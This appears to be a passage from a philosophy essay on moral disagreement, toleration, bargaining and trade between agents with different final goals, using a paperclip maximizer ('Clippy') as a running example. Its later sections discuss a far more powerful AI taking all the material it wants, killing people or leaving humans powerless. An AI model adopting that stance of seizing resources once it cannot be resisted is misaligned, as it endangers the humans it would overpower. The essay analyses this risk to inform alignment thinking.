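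He also thinks disagreement can weaken the case for realism in less direct ways. Growing agreement among scientists is often a reason to think they are discovering something real, but moral realists can make less use of this argument if people disagree about morality. Disagreement also makes it hard to claim that moral truths are self-evident, because everyone who understood a self-evident truth would accept it. But philosophers disagree about realism too, so if disagreement showed that there was no truth about a question, there would be no truth about whether realism is false.

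### Learning from similar agents without moral truths

If realism is false, Ruth's judge can't be evidence of a moral truth independent of everyone's attitudes. But another person's values can still be evidence of what Ruth would value on reflection, depending on how similar she and that person are.

Suppose Tom has never spent much time alone and wonders whether he would come to value solitude for its own sake. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance that he would. His sister, who is very like him, used to find the idea dull, but after a year in a remote cottage she values solitude for its own sake. Tom thinks there was a 70 percent chance that she would come to value it if he would too, and a 20 percent chance if he wouldn't. His odds rise from 3:7 to 3:2, so he should now be 60 percent confident that he would come to value it.

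Tom can learn about himself from his sister, though she hasn't discovered that solitude is good for everyone and needn't be especially wise. He might learn much less from a brilliant stranger with a completely different temperament. If a visitor from another species loved solitude, and would have been just as likely to love it whatever Tom was like, Tom should keep his estimate at 30 percent.

How his sister came to her view also matters. If she had come to value solitude only because a cult cut her off from her friends, Tom might expect the same treatment to make him value solitude too, without thinking it would show what he really values. And if Tom is like Elena, who would become a doctor or a musician depending on which work she tried first, his sister's experience shows him only one way his values could develop.

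Tom can't learn from Clippy's love of paperclips whether he would value solitude. But Clippy may be extremely good at predicting people, and if it had studied Tom for long enough, it might know better than his sister what he would value after a year alone. If it had no reason to deceive him, he should take its prediction seriously, even though he has no reason to share its goal.

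## What agents with different final goals have reason to do

Tom has no reason to share Clippy's goal, but he may still have to deal with Clippy. Clippy might want the steel in his car and might offer him something in exchange. He could give way, bargain, fight or leave Clippy alone. What he has reason to do depends partly on what he values and partly on how strong each of them is.

### Tolerance and conquest

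People sometimes argue that if no values are correct, nobody should impose their values on others. In 1921 Benito Mussolini drew the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. He argued that since all ideologies are equally fictions, everyone has the right to invent one and impose it with all his energy.

If no final goal is correct, in the sense that there are no reasons independent of anyone's aims, then there is no such reason to be tolerant or to conquer anyone. Mussolini could say that if nothing is wrong, conquest isn't wrong, but then resisting him isn't wrong either. A woman who wants other people to live as they choose can go on wanting this, and a tyrant can go on wanting to rule them. Clippy wouldn't change its plans, because learning that no goal is correct wouldn't help it make more paperclips.

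Bernard Williams, in *Interlude* (1972), criticizes a popular argument for tolerance that he calls vulgar relativism:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. What is right for a society is whatever helps it to function.
3. So it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that the first step rules out. Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. The relativist begins by saying that sacrifice was right for the Ashanti, and ends by saying that it was wrong for outsiders to interfere. But by his own definition, he can say only that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for the outsiders' society, meaning that it helped that society to function. Williams doubts that this was true, and it isn't what the relativist meant.

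The second step has problems too, because it is unclear what it takes for a society to survive. If its values are part of what makes it that society, it trivially can't survive without them. If it survives as long as its members live and have descendants, it can usually survive the loss of many of its values. Welsh people could live on without the Welsh language, though some Welsh nationalists talk as if Welsh society would die with it. Williams accepts that people who lose their institutions may live on without hope. He thinks a fact like this would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to interfere, but wouldn't settle the decision.

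He traces the relativist's mistake to the hope of deriving, from disagreement alone, a rule for how to treat those who disagree with us. Societies with different values may also disagree about how to treat other societies. A society that prizes conquest won't accept a rule of non-interference just because its neighbors have other customs. A relativist can consistently say that her own society values tolerance, but this doesn't establish a universal duty that binds the conquerors too.

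Williams also thinks it would be strange if people had to accept whatever they found abroad. Aztec human sacrifice horrified the soldiers who went to Mexico with Cortés. He doesn't consider this reaction merely parochial, since it showed that they regarded the Aztecs as human beings. Even if the soldiers had no right to be in Mexico, Williams argues, a burglar who finds the owner of a house trying to murder someone isn't obliged to stand by because he is trespassing. He isn't excusing colonialism, and he says that interference has often been more brutal than the practices it was meant to stop. He concludes that we need moral arguments to decide when interference is wrong, and can't settle it by defining "right".

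### Enoch's argument from impartiality

Compromise seems appropriate in some conflicts and absurd in others. Enoch uses this difference to argue for objective moral truths in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). In *shameless realism goes robust*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he describes two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla. Neither should insist on their own flavor, and perhaps they should order strawberry.

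In his review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, Andrew Sepielli illustrates the contrast with two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for its owner, and the other thinks they should torture it. The first person shouldn't agree to decide by tossing a coin.

Enoch's main target is a simple subjectivist, who thinks that moral judgments only report or express the speaker's preferences. The argument against this view is:

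1. When people have to decide what to do together, and they are in conflict only because their preferences differ, they should step back and look for an impartial solution. It is wrong for either to insist.
2. If subjectivism is true, people with conflicting moral judgments are in this kind of conflict.
3. So if subjectivism is true, they should look for an impartial solution.
4. But in some moral conflicts, such as the one about the dog, a person may stand firm.
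5. So subjectivism is false.

Enoch thinks moral conflicts are more like factual ones. Björnsson and Francén Olinder give an example in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, where two people are trying to defuse a bomb. One thinks they should cut the red wire, and the other thinks they should cut the blue one, which would set off the bomb. The first person is right, so they shouldn't compromise.

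He excludes cases where the disagreement should make you doubt your own judgment, as the reliable judge's opinion should make Ruth doubt hers, and cases where standing firm would have very bad consequences. He also admits that the duty to step back has many exceptions, and Manne and Sobel give some in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*. If you have two watches and a friend with none wants both, you needn't give him one. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and he wants you to eat dog food, you needn't mix the two. A subjectivist can try to place moral conflicts among the exceptions, a reply that appears in *Robust realism* (2026), a course handout on Enoch.

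The first step is itself a moral norm, and subjectivism doesn't require anyone to apply it to every conflict. A subjectivist may want to compromise about ice cream but not about torture. Enoch might complain that this just repeats the difference he wanted the subjectivist to explain. But Sepielli, who mentions the subjectivist's reply in a note, suggests that it seems like a poor explanation only to someone who has already rejected subjectivism.

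She can also say more about why the two conflicts differ. Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest that moral attitudes exist to help people cooperate when their wishes clash. Someone who judges that the dog shouldn't suffer has already considered the other person's wish to torture it. If she then treated her judgment as just another wish to weigh against his, it couldn't settle such conflicts.

Sepielli adds that the dog is also a party to the conflict. Its interest in avoiding torture is much stronger than anyone's interest in torturing it, so an impartial solution would protect the dog. Enoch has objected that a similar reply treats the wish to torture the dog as a weak reason to do so, when it is no reason at all. Sepielli answers that being impartial between people doesn't mean giving weight to their cruel tastes.

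Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, similarly defends expressivism. He points out that, unlike a taste for tennis or ice cream, some attitudes are ones people endorse on reflection, would hate to lose and want others to share. He imagines two nations that claim the same river island, which is central to each nation's identity. Even if neither has the better claim, he thinks each may refuse to toss a coin for it, at least if refusing won't lead to disaster. They might find a better solution later, such as joint ownership.

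Perhaps whether someone may stand firm in a conflict depends on how important it is that she gets her way. Manne and Sobel test this idea by varying the importance of a conflict separately from whether it is moral. In one pair of cases, Jack wants to add shrimp to the vegetarian meals he shares with his wife, Jill. She refuses in one case because she finds shrimp disgusting, and in the other because she thinks eating it is wrong. Manne and Sobel think she may stand firm in both, since being able to refuse a food is more important than being able to eat everything one likes. In another case, two friends who want to volunteer together disagree about whether it is morally better to help a film society or help give tennis lessons to troubled teenagers.

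| | Conflict of preferences | Moral conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Not very important | Chocolate or vanilla: compromise | Film society or tennis lessons: compromise |
| Important | Jill finds shrimp disgusting: she may refuse | Whether to torture the dog: stand firm |

In these cases, the importance of the conflict seems to matter more than whether it is moral. Realists could still say that only they can explain what makes something important. But that would be a different argument, and expressivists think they can talk about importance too.

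Manne and Sobel also imagine someone who agrees that torturing a dog is wrong and wants to do it because it is wrong. His companion has no moral disagreement with him, but she should certainly refuse to compromise. Clippy may similarly know that it is wrong to put a stranger in agony and want the paperclip anyway. We needn't compromise with Clippy just because it has a preference rather than a rival moral view.

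Enoch's argument counts against the view that moral judgments are exactly like tastes in ice cream, but he admits that nobody holds a view that crude. The argument also gives no practical help to Clippy and the pencil maximizer, because even if they have a duty to step back from their preferences, neither cares about it. They will compromise only if doing so leads to more paperclips and more pencils.

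### Decency toward agents with alien goals

Humans may have reasons to treat an agent with strange goals decently even when they have nothing to gain. Carlsmith defends this with a story about humans who love paperclips. They obey the law and are kind to their neighbors, but they spend most of their own money on paperclips. People with broadly liberal values would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors.

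In the usual story, Clippy kills people, takes their property, and fills the universe with something worthless. Carlsmith thinks we should keep our objection to the killing and theft separate from our objection to the worthless result. We may use force to stop someone from killing us, but usually not to make our neighbors choose better hobbies. He calls a preference "meddling" if it is about what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

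Carlsmith then imagines that the paperclip lovers work so hard and so well that they come to control most of humanity's resources. They never break the law, and everyone else keeps a large and secure home, but most of the galaxies that humans reach become paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he compares resisting it to racing another country to settle empty land, which doesn't justify the same violence as defending one's own country from invasion.

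Carlsmith defends an attitude he calls niceness. A nice agent gives some weight to what other agents want, for their sake. If an alien doesn't want to die, that is a reason not to kill it, even if we could make something better out of its atoms. Having better goals than Clippy isn't enough to be nice. The AI in Bostrom's example, which replaces humans with something better at feeling pleasure, isn't nice either.

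An agent can give weight to what others want without giving it equal weight, and can sometimes give it none. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because it would count the preferences of sadists. He also thinks it can be right to cross a boundary to stop someone from torturing people behind it. But he thinks that if a visitor found a planet of peaceful paperclip makers who never suffered and were never very happy, the visitor should mostly leave them alone.

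In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith says that he likes being "nice when it's cheap". If humans controlled a thousand galaxies, they could give one to an agent with modest goals and satisfy it almost completely. Clippy would be harder to satisfy. One galaxy would let it make an enormous number of paperclips, but only a thousandth of what it could make with all of them, so it would still want the other 999.

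It is also doubtful whether we would be doing Clippy any good. If it has no feelings, someone who thinks that only happiness and suffering matter will see no reason to give it anything. Carlsmith is more open than most people to respecting agents that aren't conscious. One of his reasons is that aliens with a slightly different concept of consciousness might decide that humans aren't conscious in their sense and treat us as mere objects. We would want them to be less confident that their concept was the one that mattered. This is a good reason to be cautious about minds we don't understand, but a weaker reason to give a galaxy to an agent that we know feels nothing.

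Carlsmith's argument relies on values that many humans already have. He doesn't expect all agents to share them, so he isn't offering Clippy a reason to be nice to us. He also warns that gentleness can be dangerous. Timothy Treadwell spent his summers among grizzly bears in Alaska without bear spray or a fence around his camp, until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith thinks bears deserve moral concern, but Treadwell could have cared about them and still put up a fence.

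### Dividing what both agents want

People who don't wish to be decent to one another may still keep the peace. Seventeenth-century Holland treated its religious minorities more tolerantly than Spain did. Williams, in *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, suggests that such practices may have to rest on something other than a tolerant attitude. For instance, two groups that detest each other might both decide that fighting would do them too much harm. Clippy and the pencil maximizer can reason the same way.

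Suppose two agents want the same 100 tonnes of material, and each cares only about how many tonnes it can expect to get. A war would destroy 20 tonnes, and the winner would take the other 80. If they are equally likely to win, each expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 tonnes from a war. Any split that gives each of them more than 40 tonnes is therefore better for both than fighting.

There are many such splits, including 55–45 and 45–55. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed a way to choose among them. He assumed that a reasonable bargain should meet four conditions:

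- No other available bargain would be better for one agent without being worse for the other.
- If the agents are in identical positions, they do equally well.
- The result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each agent's utility.
- Taking away options that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The agents should choose the bargain that maximizes the product of their gains, where each agent's gain is how much better it does than it would without a deal. If Clippy gets x tonnes, the pencil maximizer gets 100 − x, so its gain over a war is 60 − x. The product is

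(x − 40) × (60 − x)

The product of the gains is largest when x is 50. Each agent then gains 10 tonnes, and the product is 100. At a 55–45 split, the gains would be 15 and 5 tonnes, and the product would be 75.

Now suppose Clippy would win with probability 0.75. It expects 0.75 × 80 = 60 tonnes from a war, and the pencil maximizer expects 20. The product of their gains is (x − 60) × (80 − x), which is largest when x is 70.

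| Clippy's chance of winning | What each expects from war | Nash's bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Clippy 40, pencil maximizer 40 | Clippy 50, pencil maximizer 50 |
| 0.75 | Clippy 60, pencil maximizer 20 | Clippy 70, pencil maximizer 30 |

In both cases, the agents split equally the 20 tonnes that a war would have destroyed. But Clippy gets 70 tonnes in the second case only because it is more dangerous, which isn't what Enoch means by an impartial solution. Nash's conditions also don't guarantee that real bargainers will follow his rule. A stubborn pencil maximizer might hold out for 35 tonnes and get them.

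An ordinary person might do worse than the pencil maximizer even with the same chance of winning. She needs some of the material to live, so an even chance of 80 tonnes or nothing would frighten her much more than you would expect from these figures. She would accept a smaller share to avoid the risk, and Clippy could take advantage of this.

### Trade

Agents sometimes benefit from having different goals. Suppose Clippy and the pencil maximizer each own 30 tonnes of steel and 30 tonnes of wood. Clippy can use only steel, and the pencil maximizer can use only wood because it no longer puts metal bands on its pencils. If Clippy swaps all its wood for all the pencil maximizer's steel, each will have 60 tonnes it can use instead of 30.

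Clippy and the pencil maximizer can swap wood for steel without caring about each other's goals. If both had wanted steel, they would have had no reason to swap and might have fought over it. Clippy may still refuse to trade if it expects a war later, since 30 more tonnes of wood might help the pencil maximizer win. But if the extra steel would help Clippy just as much, the swap needn't change its chances of winning.

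Toby Ord describes a similar exchange between people with different moral views in *Moral Trade* (2015). Suppose one donor plans to give $1,000 to a group that campaigns for gun control, and another plans to give $1,000 to a group that campaigns against it. Their donations would roughly cancel out. If both also care about poverty, they can agree to give the money to a charity for the poor instead. The charity gets $2,000, and neither side of the gun control debate gains an advantage. Both donors prefer this result, though they still disagree about gun control.

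A trade can also involve changes in behavior. A vegetarian might agree to give 1 percent of her income to the poor if a friend who cares about poverty stops eating meat. She thinks his change of diet does more good than her money would otherwise have done, and he values her donation more than eating meat. They don't need to decide which cause is more important, or whether there is a fact of the matter.

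Ord points out that the two friends need to trust each other in more than one way. She has to believe that he has stopped eating meat and also that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal, which is harder to check. If people will pay others to give up harmful plans, someone might invent a harmful plan in order to be paid to drop it. Some moral views also rule out certain trades. A vegetarian who thinks she must never eat meat can't agree to eat one steak even if ten people will become vegetarians in return, though one who wants as few animals as possible to suffer might accept.

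### When bargains fail

Wars destroy things, so it seems both sides could always do better by agreeing to the outcome they expect from the war and sharing what they save by not fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that understand this still fight. The three explanations he considered also apply to the two maximizers.

One explanation is private information. Suppose Clippy and the pencil maximizer each have secret weapons, and each thinks it has a 0.75 chance of winning. Each expects 60 tonnes from a war, but there are only 100 tonnes to divide, so no split will satisfy both. They could solve this by honestly telling each other how strong they are. But if their chances are really equal, Clippy would get 50 tonnes by being honest, and 70 if it could persuade the pencil maximizer that it would win with probability 0.75.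 The pencil maximizer knows this, so it won't believe Clippy. Clippy could prove its strength by showing its weapons, but then the pencil maximizer might learn how to defend against them.

The two sides may also agree about their strengths but be unable to make binding promises. Suppose their chances are equal today, but Clippy is growing quickly and will have a 0.9 chance of winning in a year. Neither can use the material until then. If they agree on a 50–50 split now, Clippy can threaten war next year and demand a new deal. Clippy would then expect 72 tonnes from a war and the pencil maximizer 8, so Nash's bargain would be 82–18. The pencil maximizer can foresee this. It expects 40 tonnes if it attacks today and only 18 if it waits, so it attacks.

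Both would prefer to keep the 50–50 split forever, since each expects only 40 tonnes from fighting now. Clippy would gladly promise not to ask for more, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. It would need some way to commit itself, such as giving up the factories that are making it stronger, or visibly changing its goals so that it minds breaking promises.

Fearon's third explanation is that some things can't be divided. If the maximizers want a single machine that only one of them can use, they can't split it 50–50. They could toss a coin, which gives each the same chance as an evenly matched war without the risk of wrecking the machine. But the loser gets nothing and may still have an even chance of taking the machine by force, so they need a way to make the loser accept the result. Alternatively, the one that keeps the machine could compensate the other with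 steel or wood.

Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than the other two, because states can usually make such payments. The nations in Sinclair's example might refuse them, since selling the island would seem like a betrayal of what it means to them. Clippy would not refuse for that reason, because it will give up anything if it expects more paperclips in return.

All these bargains depend on each side being able to make the other lose something in a fight. Suppose Clippy is certain to win. If the war would still destroy 20 tonnes, Clippy expects to end up with 80, and Nash's bargain gives the pencil maximizer 10 tonnes for not fighting. If the war would destroy only one tonne, the pencil maximizer gets half a tonne. If Clippy could win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to offer any of the material, or to swap its wood for steel it could take.

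Carlsmith accepts that the practical benefits of tolerance often depend on agents having roughly comparable power. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that trade will keep humans safe from a much more powerful AI. Yudkowsky typically imagines that after very advanced AI is developed, either the AI systems or the humans will have all the power. Carlsmith thinks there may first be important periods when neither side does. He would like people to use those periods to work toward a future in which AI systems with different values have a fair share of power, so that those systems have a reason to help bring it about.

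In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that rules of justice and property wouldn't apply between us and them. If Clippy became strong enough, humans would be in the position of these creatures, and Clippy has no humane feelings to restrain it.
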